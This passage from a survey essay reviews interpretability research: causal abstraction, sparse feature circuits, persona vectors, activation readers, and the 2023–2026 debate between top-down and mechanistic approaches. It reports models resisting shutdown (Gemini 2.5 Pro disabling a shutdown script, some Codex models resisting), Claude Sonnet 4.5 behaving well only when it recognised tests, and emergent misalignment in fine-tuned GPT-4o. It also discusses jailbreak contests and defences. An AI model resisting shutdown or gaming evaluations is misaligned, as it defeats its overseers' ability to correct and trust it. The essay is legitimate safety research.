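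The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice, even without the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models on a version of the name task. Their high-level model has one variable, which records whether the second pair of names is in the same order as the first. With a non-linear alignment, interchange accuracy was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the pair-matching task of Geiger and colleagues, accuracy with rotations falls sharply by the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network keeps its variables. The fall disappeared when non-linear alignments were used.

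Sutter and colleagues also provide some of the best replies to their own objection. Their theorem proves that a perfect alignment exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples or that it would work on new inputs. The learned alignment failed when they trained and tested it on different names. When they tested the largest Pythia model at different points in training, a non-linear alignment fitted almost perfectly from the start, while the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. This is only an informal reason to prefer rotations. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

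Researchers would like to use causal abstraction to discover how networks encode information, but they have to assume something about the encoding before they begin. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using rotations where there is reason to think the variable lies along straight directions. But in the exclusive-or networks, a false hypothesis passed with only a rotation, so restricting the alignment doesn't remove the need for a demanding high-level model. It is probably safest to report a score together with the kind of alignment allowed and the results on a network with random weights and on inputs unlike those used for training. Wu and colleagues had done all three for Alpaca two years earlier.

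### When several explanations pass

A behaviour can have more than one explanation partly because researchers are free to choose the alignment. Méloux and colleagues showed that several explanations can still fit when the alignment may use only sets of neurons. Besides the circuit-based explanations described earlier, they counted the ways to match an algorithm to a small network with perfect interchange accuracy. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

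These explanations are incompatible by the standard of Méloux and colleagues, which applies when two explanations have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, since several circuits can be equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues think applying causal abstraction in full would help, which means accounting for all of the network's states and giving causal reasons for leaving out any component.

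They also question whether a unique explanation is a reasonable goal. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison is less reassuring for networks, since a researcher can intervene on the neurons about which two explanations disagree. If two explanations agree on the swaps tried so far, researchers need more experiments to find out whether they agree about every possible intervention, which would make them like the two formulations.

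Zhimin Hu and others argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers often take evidence for one claim as evidence for a stronger one. Finding information in an activation doesn't show that the network uses it, and finding that a component matters doesn't show what it does. For example, briefly silencing one brain region stops zebra finches from singing, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so the first experiment alone would exaggerate the region's role. An interchange intervention gives better evidence of a component's role than silencing does, because it tests a specific prediction about what the component carries.

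Hu and others add that knowing the roles of several components isn't enough to establish a mechanism, because researchers also need to know how those roles depend on each other. In a 2016 experiment on mice preparing to move, silencing one side of a motor area disturbed its activity, which then quickly recovered. When the researchers silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one side could have shown. The equivalent in causal abstraction is to replace the values of several variables at once, taking each new value from a different source, which the method of Geiger and colleagues allows.

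The last principle from Hu and others is to look for what stays the same across multiple explanations. They cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others in which separately trained sparse autoencoders found different individual features that spanned much the same subspaces. In that case the subspace is a safer unit of explanation than any one feature.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

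All these tests need someone to propose an algorithm. Sun and Toneva regard a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network implements the proposed algorithm. They have also developed a way to test the narrower question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, without specifying that algorithm. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

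To apply this, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the algorithm. In each of $n$ rounds, they check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network, and then do the same for the second network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. If $s$ is the number of times the network's own variant is closer, the score is

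$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is near 1. If a network's own variant is always closer, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0.

The test used the task of checking that a list contains every number from 1 to 10, with six hand-written algorithms (four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates) and 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other looked for duplicates averaged 0.01, so the score seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, not just whether they are identical.

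On the name task, Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models, which other researchers had found to use a different circuit. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. The largest Pythia model, with 2.8 billion weights, matched one with 160 million. A researcher could perhaps explain the small model and apply the explanation to the large one, which would avoid much of the work of studying large models directly.

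But a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why. The method also requires finding a circuit in each network before making the variants. Other researchers had already found the circuits for the name task, so the comparison made it unnecessary to explain the larger model, though someone still had to locate its parts.

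## Tracing a concept found in activations to its causes

Nobody has a good hypothesis to test about the algorithm behind something like honesty, but middle-out methods don't need one. Researchers start from a single concept vector or feature, then trace backwards to what produces it and forwards to what it affects. If this works, they can explain a concept that people care about and learn where in the network it comes from.

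### The procedure

Zou and colleagues applied the first two of the procedure's four steps to honesty. They found a direction for it, then steered with that direction to check that the model's answers depended on it.

The third step is to decompose the vector into features. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in a sparse autoencoder's list, researchers look for a short sum that comes close to the concept vector $v$:

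$$v \approx \sum_i c_i d_i$$

If the honesty vector turned out to consist mostly of a feature for truthful statements and a negative amount of a feature for the topic of lying, that would explain the lie detector's false alarms. But the autoencoder learned to rebuild whole activations, in which no feature has a negative value, while a concept vector is a difference between activations and can include negative amounts of a feature. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, discussed below, handles this by listing the features that promote a trait separately from those that suppress it.

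The last step is to trace which components write to the direction and which read from it. An activation in the residual stream is a sum of contributions $o_c$ from earlier components, so (apart from rescaling) the concept's score is a sum too:

$$v^\top h = \sum_c v^\top o_c$$

If the score is 6, a researcher might find that one MLP contributed 4, one attention head 3, and everything else −1. Downstream, steering with strength $\alpha$ adds $\alpha\, w^\top v$ to the input of a later neuron with input weights $w$. If $w^\top v$ is 0, steering doesn't affect that neuron directly. These sums show only which connections are possible, because the neuron may be inactive on the input being studied. Researchers still have to patch the components to confirm that they matter.

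Few studies complete all four steps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Zhimin Hu and others recommend a looser version, in which a researcher first finds structure in a population of neurons, then asks whether particular circuits or neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, started from features and traced the connections between them in Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on its attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer. The autoencoders did not capture between 1% and 15% of the variance, so the team kept each autoencoder's error as a separate node in the circuit, as Ameisen and colleagues later did in their attribution graphs.

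One task was to choose the verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". The right verb is "does", to match "athlete", but "managers" is nearer. The team estimated how much the model's preference between two verb forms would change if each feature took its value from a sentence with a plural subject. The gradient estimate described earlier can miss such an effect. Suppose a feature's value rises from 1 to 5, but the feature affects the output only above 2, adding 1 for each unit after that. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at the starting value is 0, so the simple estimate is 0. Marks and colleagues therefore also used the average gradient at ten points between the two values. In this example the gradient is 1 at eight of the ten points, which gives an estimate of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

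Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on these tasks. When the team built circuits from neurons instead, they needed about 1,500 to account for half. But the comparison favours features. Each error node contains everything its autoencoder missed, and performance collapsed when the team removed the errors in the residual stream. They also counted each coordinate of an activation as a "neuron", even in the residual stream, where coordinates have no fixed role. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can also be small.

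The circuit that people read and labelled was smaller still, with 86 nodes. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and then promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the phrase about the managers and carry the subject's number across it. This is a clear account of how the model could do the task, but the circuit reproduced only 21% of the model's performance.

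The team also tested whether the features were useful. They trained a classifier on biographies to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender. They then found a circuit of 67 features behind its decisions. A person inspected each feature and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. The team calls this method SHIFT. The test biographies had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so if the classifier ignored gender, its predictions should match gender only 50% of the time.

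| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier that sees only scores on concept vectors | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

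SHIFT beat the method based on concept vectors by about 5 points on profession and 8 points in the worst group, and nobody had to name gender as the problem in advance. So the bottom-up material added something, but the person judged a list of features without using the connections between them. The gain came from having readable units and knowing which of them affected the decision, and the connections may have added nothing.

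Tracing circuits did help in another experiment. The team automatically grouped contexts into thousands of clusters that seemed to involve the same behaviour, then found a circuit for each cluster. In one cluster, the model continued a sequence by predicting the next number. Its circuit contained general features for succession, along with narrow ones that recognised a pattern such as "A3 … A" and copied information from the 3. This seemingly uniform behaviour came from at least two mechanisms, which a single concept vector for "the next number" would have hidden.

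### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned to give bad answers in one narrow area begins to behave badly in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were to rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme.

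The team at OpenAI compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning to look for the cause. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained at the middle layer on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They measured how active each feature was on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that made it misbehave most without making it incoherent.

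The strongest feature responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. The team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm. The team suggests that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pretraining data, that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those who would give it, and that the misbehaviour spreads because these characters also do other bad things.

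A change in the toxic persona feature also perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models, though this was a somewhat easy test because the team had picked the feature using many of the same models. Better evidence comes from mixtures of good and bad training data. The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only at higher proportions, 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer monitoring the feature could therefore have been warned before the behaviour changed.

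A simple concept vector, made by subtracting the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's, might have steered the behaviour as well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes earlier work in which separately fine-tuned models converged on nearly the same direction. The autoencoder features helped explain what the direction represents, and so why car advice is connected to robbing banks. They also separated parts of the effect. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. The researchers say they made faster progress with autoencoders than with simpler top-down methods, but they don't report a measured comparison.

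However, they didn't take the fourth step. They examined one layer and didn't trace which components activate the toxic persona or respond to it. They suggest that a full account may require studying circuits.

Later work has tested the claim that the persona existed before fine-tuning. The 2026 paper on persona subspaces extracted the subspace from a model before it was misaligned, and compared interventions on it with interventions on random subspaces of the same size. Extracting the subspace beforehand makes the design stronger, because a direction found in a misaligned model could be a result of the fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features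 for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

Vetter and colleagues then looked for causes outside the network. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to the features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This fits the idea that the model learned the characters from ordinary human writing. Proving it would require training a model without such stories and checking whether the features still formed.

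### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic took a more top-down route to the same subject with persona vectors, which are concept vectors for character traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied their method to 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic". For each trait, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The researchers collect 2,400 responses of each kind, and a judge scores how strongly each response shows the trait from 0 to 100. They keep the traits for which the prompts made a large enough difference. Each trait's vector is the average activation over the encouraged responses minus the average over the discouraged ones.

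Zou and colleagues gave their model statements and varied the instruction. Here the vector comes from text in which a judge has confirmed that the model displays the trait. That removes one source of error, but the vector will still include anything else that tends to accompany the trait, such as longer answers or a particular tone.

Decomposition can help find such extras. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) applies it to personality traits in an 8-billion-weight model, using an autoencoder trained on chat conversations at one layer. It ranks features by their relevance to each trait, then intervenes on the highest-ranked ones. A researcher can read the list and discard features unrelated to personality, as the person in the SHIFT experiment discarded features for gender.

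A list of features can't explain why some persona vectors interfere with each other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined pairs of these vectors and found that either both traits stayed strong, one suppressed the other, or both weakened. Steering only adds the vectors to the model's activations, so if the two don't overlap much, the interference has to come from later components that take them as input. Finding those components would require tracing a circuit.

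### Two causes of jealousy

The causes of a concept can also be other concepts. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan studied how eight open models judge jealousy. Psychologists have found that people feel jealous of someone's success mainly when that person outdid them and the subject is important to how they see themselves. Shou and Guan used 200 pairs of short stories to find a vector for each of these factors, for jealousy, and for a placebo (whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday). They then removed from each factor's vector whatever it shared with the others.

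In the middle and later layers, they predicted each story's score along the jealousy vector from its scores along the three factor vectors. Both psychological factors had large weights, and the weekday had a weight near zero. In steering experiments, adding or subtracting either psychological factor's vector moved the models' jealousy ratings in the expected direction, and the weekday vector had little effect.

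Shou and Guan conclude that the models represent jealousy as a weighted sum of the factors, and also that the other person's superiority acts as a trigger while personal relevance amplifies it. These are different claims. The rule they used to label the stories shows why:

| Other person did better? | Subject matters to the narrator? | Jealousy by the rule | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 4.25 |
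| Yes | No | 2 | 2.75 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1.75 |
| No | No | 1 | 0.25 |

Under the rule, relevance adds 3 points only if the other person did better. A weighted sum has to add the same amount in both cases, here 1.5. If all four kinds of story are equally common, the sum still accounts for 79% of the variance, so a good fit doesn't show that a model adds the factors together.

Finding the mechanism would add a lot in this case. If the models use a trigger and an amplifier, some component should respond to relevance only when the other person did better, and a researcher could look for it. Shou and Guan didn't trace any components, so their account covers only the relationships between vectors.

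### A part of the activation that the model can talk about

Another way to investigate a concept vector is to ask which part of it the rest of the network uses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this for Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation at some layer would affect the words the model produces now or later. For layer $\ell$ they compute

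$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. They average over positions and 1,000 prompts. A single prompt would show what the model is about to say in that context, but the average shows what an activation generally disposes it to say. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the table that converts final activations into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The team calls the activations that combine a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, the J-space.

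In one experiment, researchers made a concept vector from the activation just before Claude answers "Tell me about" some concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. They split the vector into the part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to swap its choice for another. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also kept the relevant J-space directions at their normal values, swapping the remainder had no effect.

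The team had scaled all the swaps to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, since $\sqrt{0.065} \approx 0.25$. The swap therefore enlarged it considerably, so the 59% shows that the direction is effective, but not how much it contributes at its normal size. The result is also partly expected, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words.

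Reasoning that the model never puts into words is a better test. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". The team then made ordinary concept vectors for such unspoken steps, without using the lens, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, and swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time. When the J-space directions were held at their normal values, swapping the remainder worked only 6% of the time.

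Other tasks don't depend on these directions. The lens showed "Spanish" while Claude read a Spanish passage, whatever the task. When the team swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A researcher who had tested a "Spanish" vector only by asking questions would have wrongly concluded that it controls the language the model writes in.

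Gurnee and colleagues also traced how J-space directions connect to the network's weights. They report that these directions interact with components in earlier and later layers more broadly than other directions do, as one would expect if many circuits use them to exchange information. This is the fourth step of the procedure, applied to a whole class of directions rather than one concept.

Here, tracing the mechanism did add to what the concept vector showed, because it revealed that most of the vector has little to do with what the model can report or reason about. The lens is an approximation, though, and its basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. In the team's tests, swaps involving small numbers often failed, and it isn't clear whether the model does simple arithmetic elsewhere or stores numbers in a form the lens misses. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces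 a small example on an open model, which provides some independent support.

The name comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They explain that they had discussed the work with the team before the paper was final, and that it changed partly in response to their questions.

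### Models trained to describe activations

All these methods require people to read lists of features or words. Some researchers instead train a second model to read the activations and describe them in ordinary language.

In a predictive concept decoder, an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder predicts the model's behaviour from that list alone. According to *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post about the method, training starts with many activations and outputs from web text and continues with questions that a user might ask. The score is how often the predictions match what the model does.

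An activation oracle is a language model that takes activations as part of its input. Researchers train it on questions about those activations whose answers are already known, then score it on whether it answers new questions correctly. It was one of the better interpretability tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits.

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic announced in May 2026, replaces the list of features in a sparse autoencoder with text. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The description is good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

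These readers don't fit either approach. They differ from concept vectors because researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance and no fixed direction corresponds to the answer, and from circuits because they don't identify components or connections. The post on predictive concept decoders presents this as an advantage, arguing that a reader trained on enough data would have to learn how the network works to predict it, and that sparse lists of concepts are valuable mainly because people can inspect them.

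The main objection is that a reader may invent what it reports. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's warning that the verbalizer "could in principle perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". For example, an activation might contain enough information about a prompt for a capable reader to work out that the prompt looks like a safety test. The reader might then report that the model suspects a test, even if the model never drew that conclusion. The blog post argues that such a method fails both as an explanation and as a safety monitor. Anthropic also says that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description.

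There is some evidence that trained readers do this. The tuned lens, a much simpler reader, is trained to predict a model's output from its intermediate activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that on problems with an unspoken step, it tends to skip to the output and miss the step. On the question about the spider, a reader like this might show "8" and never "spider", because it can predict the answer without reporting how the model gets there. A predictive concept decoder is also trained to predict behaviour, so it could have the same fault.

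Activation readers differ in how much their design limits made-up claims. In a natural language autoencoder, a false claim shouldn't normally help rebuild the activation, but one that does no harm to the reconstruction might go unpenalized. A researcher could test a claim by deleting it from the description and checking whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. With a predictive concept decoder, a researcher can see which concepts the decoder received, although its answer could still go beyond them.

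Neither check shows that the model uses the information. A researcher can test whether it does by intervening on the activations. If the reader's output indicates that the model suspects a test, the researcher can find a direction for that suspicion, remove it, and see whether the behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with their lens, which showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" in some safety evaluations. When they removed those directions, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before.

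## How the debate changed between 2022 and 2026

In 2023 the top-down and bottom-up approaches looked more like rivals than they did by 2026, when it was hard to assign either Anthropic or OpenAI to one side. Anthropic is best known for tracing circuits, but its researchers also developed persona vectors. OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, usually considered a bottom-up tool, to find a single direction they could use to steer a model. Since 2023, the main argument has moved from what researchers should study inside a network to how much of the network they need to understand.

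### Before the approaches had names

Both approaches are older than their labels. Barez and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of a simple recurrent network and followed their path as the network read word by word. Around 2015, other researchers examined individual neurons in recurrent networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Elman's study looks a lot like a machine learning counterpart to the Hopfieldian view, although Zou and colleagues later wrote that the view had none.

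Bottom-up research became an organised programme in 2020, when Olah and others began the "Circuits" project. They described neural networks as interpretable features connected by understandable algorithms. Work on induction heads and the name circuit extended the programme to language models in 2022. Image and language researchers had often worked separately, and "mechanistic interpretability" became the usual name for their work as they came together.

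Steering began as a collection of techniques. In 2023 Turner and others published a series of posts ending with a method for steering a model using the difference between its activations on two prompts. Rimsky used similar vectors to make models less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), and Li and others edited activations to make answers more truthful.

Dan Hendrycks had doubts about interpretability before any of this steering work, and before the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders that he has since cited in support of his view. He has said that he left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because he was sceptical. *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022) made transparency one of its four main headings, and Hendrycks later pointed to that text as an early statement of his criticisms.

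### Naming the top-down approach

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues brought reading and steering together under the name "representation engineering". They called it a top-down approach and contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability. Their best-known argument was that representations are a better unit of analysis than neurons or circuits. They also argued that mechanistic researchers hoped to make models safer in the long term, while representation engineering could achieve many of the same aims right away. This second argument is about the purpose of the research, and someone could accept it without having a view on the best unit of analysis.

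They still asked for both kinds of research. Around the end of 2023, some other safety researchers were harsher about bottom-up work, arguing that it would probably have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful at all, and that it was very far from doing so.

### Levels instead of camps

In 2024 He and colleagues, Vilas and colleagues, and Davies and Khakzar each proposed organising the field by versions of Marr's levels instead of two camps, so that nobody would have to choose a side. But the levels don't determine which questions deserve the most money and researchers, and people argued about that the following year.

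The security researcher Nicholas Carlini often makes the point that attacks on systems nobody uses don't matter much. In *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, a talk apparently from autumn 2024, Zou applied this point to interpretability methods and argued that work on small models was having little effect on how people monitor and control real systems.

Zou's main new evidence was a method called circuit breaking. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but if a user gets past the refusal, the model usually gives the whole answer. With circuit breaking, developers identify the representations that lead to harmful answers and train the model so that its processing breaks down when it reaches them, rather than training it against particular attacks. The method is unrelated to circuits in the mechanistic sense. Zou's company, Gray Swan AI, ran a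 public competition to jailbreak 25 models. He reported that people broke all the other companies' models within about an hour, while some of his company's models, which used circuit breaking and other techniques, were still unbroken after a month.

This is better evidence of practical value than a benchmark that a method's inventors run themselves, though the company did organise the contest. Competitors could only send text to the models, and Zou acknowledged that someone with access to the weights could probably still break them. The result is also weak evidence on whether representations are the right unit for explaining a model, since a defence can work without anyone understanding why.

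Zou again supported the top-down view with an argument from emergence, this time using the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without reference to individual molecules. He also said that combining the two approaches "can be interesting". He used the labels more loosely than the 2023 paper, grouping saliency maps with mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up, whereas the paper had treated saliency maps as a separate approach.

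### Three announcements in spring 2025

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it was making sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders performed worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. In April Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the urgency of interpretability. According to AI Frontiers, he called for a greater focus on mechanistic interpretability and was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

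Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in May with the AI Frontiers essay. They wanted to put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it won't work out, though they didn't ask researchers to stop entirely. They suggested that the field was popular partly because mathematically inclined people are drawn to tidy explanations, and that the attention it received owed too much to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. They thought Amodei's comparison with MRI favoured their own side, because a brain scan shows which areas are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. Zou's team had used the same comparison in 2023 to explain representation engineering.

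### The list of disappointments

The essay's strongest claim was that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". Besides the older BERT study, the Chinchilla circuit and sparse autoencoders, Hendrycks and Hiscott listed two methods from image recognition. One was feature visualisation, in which researchers generate images that strongly activate a single neuron. Some of these images show recognisable things such as whiskers, but images not chosen for clarity tend to be abstract and strange. The other was the saliency map. A 2020 paper found that some saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values, so those maps can't show much of what the network learned.

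The individual criticisms are mostly fair, but the list is a poor test of mechanistic interpretability. It includes saliency maps, which relate inputs to outputs and don't describe a mechanism. Zou and colleagues, including Hendrycks, had put saliency maps, feature visualisation and mechanistic interpretability in three separate categories. The list also leaves out successes such as the explanation of modular addition. Hendrycks and Hiscott didn't apply the same test to their own side either. In AxBench, also from 2025, the reading procedure from *Representation Engineering* steered models slightly worse than sparse autoencoders did, although AxBench had adapted the procedure in a way that probably made it less effective.

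Potts responded to sceptics in August 2025, without naming Hendrycks. To counter the claim that interpretability hasn't improved models, he cited a 2013 method for attributing decisions to parts of an image, which its inventors used to build a leading image classifier. He also said the discovery of induction heads had led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. Because he counts free-form analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, some of his examples support studying networks in general more than they support tracing circuits.

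Potts largely agreed with Hendrycks and Hiscott about interpretability's record on safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or set of weights responsible. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term, when he expects behavioural tests to start failing. He presented this as a reason to keep working on interpretability.

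### Pragmatic and ambitious visions

Neel Nanda had led the 2023 work that reverse-engineered modular addition. At the start of December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence, and to measure progress with proxy tasks. These are tests on today's models that should indicate progress on problems researchers expect in future ones.

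Their leading example came from Anthropic. In pre-release tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might also contain concepts related to misalignment and so have caused some of the bad behaviour. The team doubts this but thinks researchers should check for it.

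The team was also critical of its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it had tried to reduce their reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. He thinks autoencoders are good at suggesting new hypotheses, but that steering vectors and linear probes work better when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

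The new policy is to try the simplest method first, even if it doesn't look inside the model. For example, the team studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown instruction came first, it always complied. They needed neither a concept vector nor a circuit. (Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally after the same clarification.)

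A few days later Leo Gao of OpenAI replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He wants to understand neural networks fully, and compares this to using a debugger, which lets a programmer watch a program's internal state, rather than printing a few values and guessing. He expects this to matter most when outward behaviour can't separate two hypotheses, for example that a model is scheming or that it isn't. He also thinks that if researchers know why a method works, it is more likely to keep working on future systems, or at least to give a warning before it fails.

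Gao disagrees that ambitious work has no useful feedback. He says the strictest tests he can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so researchers can begin with weaker tests and tighten them. His example is the name circuit, whose attention heads each have 64 channels, or more than 1,500 altogether. His team's weight-sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. His team's test was also somewhat stricter, because it replaced activity in the rest of the network with averages over the whole pretraining text. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences of the same form, which still carried information about that form. He acknowledges the comparison is awkward because his team trained new models to be easy to read, while Wang and colleagues explained an existing one.

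One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and that if researchers settle for good partial arguments, the ambitious programme becomes hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. Another replied that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less, because developers who train a model to remove a warning sign may teach it to hide the sign. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Nanda's team that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from important discoveries. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

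The disagreement depends partly on time and partly on the edge cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott had emphasised. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the possibility of advanced AI within two to five. The team thinks networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It is willing to leave the tail unexplained if it can limit the harm. Gao can't accept that as an end point, since a dangerous behaviour could hide in the tail. Hendrycks and Hiscott see the tail as a reason to expect mechanistic work to fail.

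Later in December, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposed a way to combine the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. It praised pragmatic work for its checks against real behaviour, but said such work pays too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. It called the ambitious programme indirect and "potentially impossible". Its alternative is to train an AI assistant, such as the predictive concept decoder, to take on the ambitious goal of learning how the whole model works, while people ask it only the questions they care about. This would satisfy a researcher who wants reliable answers, but Gao wants to know whether a model works for the right reasons, and for that he would need some way to check the assistant.

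### Why the unit and the goal are separate questions

The unit of analysis determines what an explanation is made of, and the goal determines how much it has to cover and what counts as success. Researchers can pair any unit with any goal.

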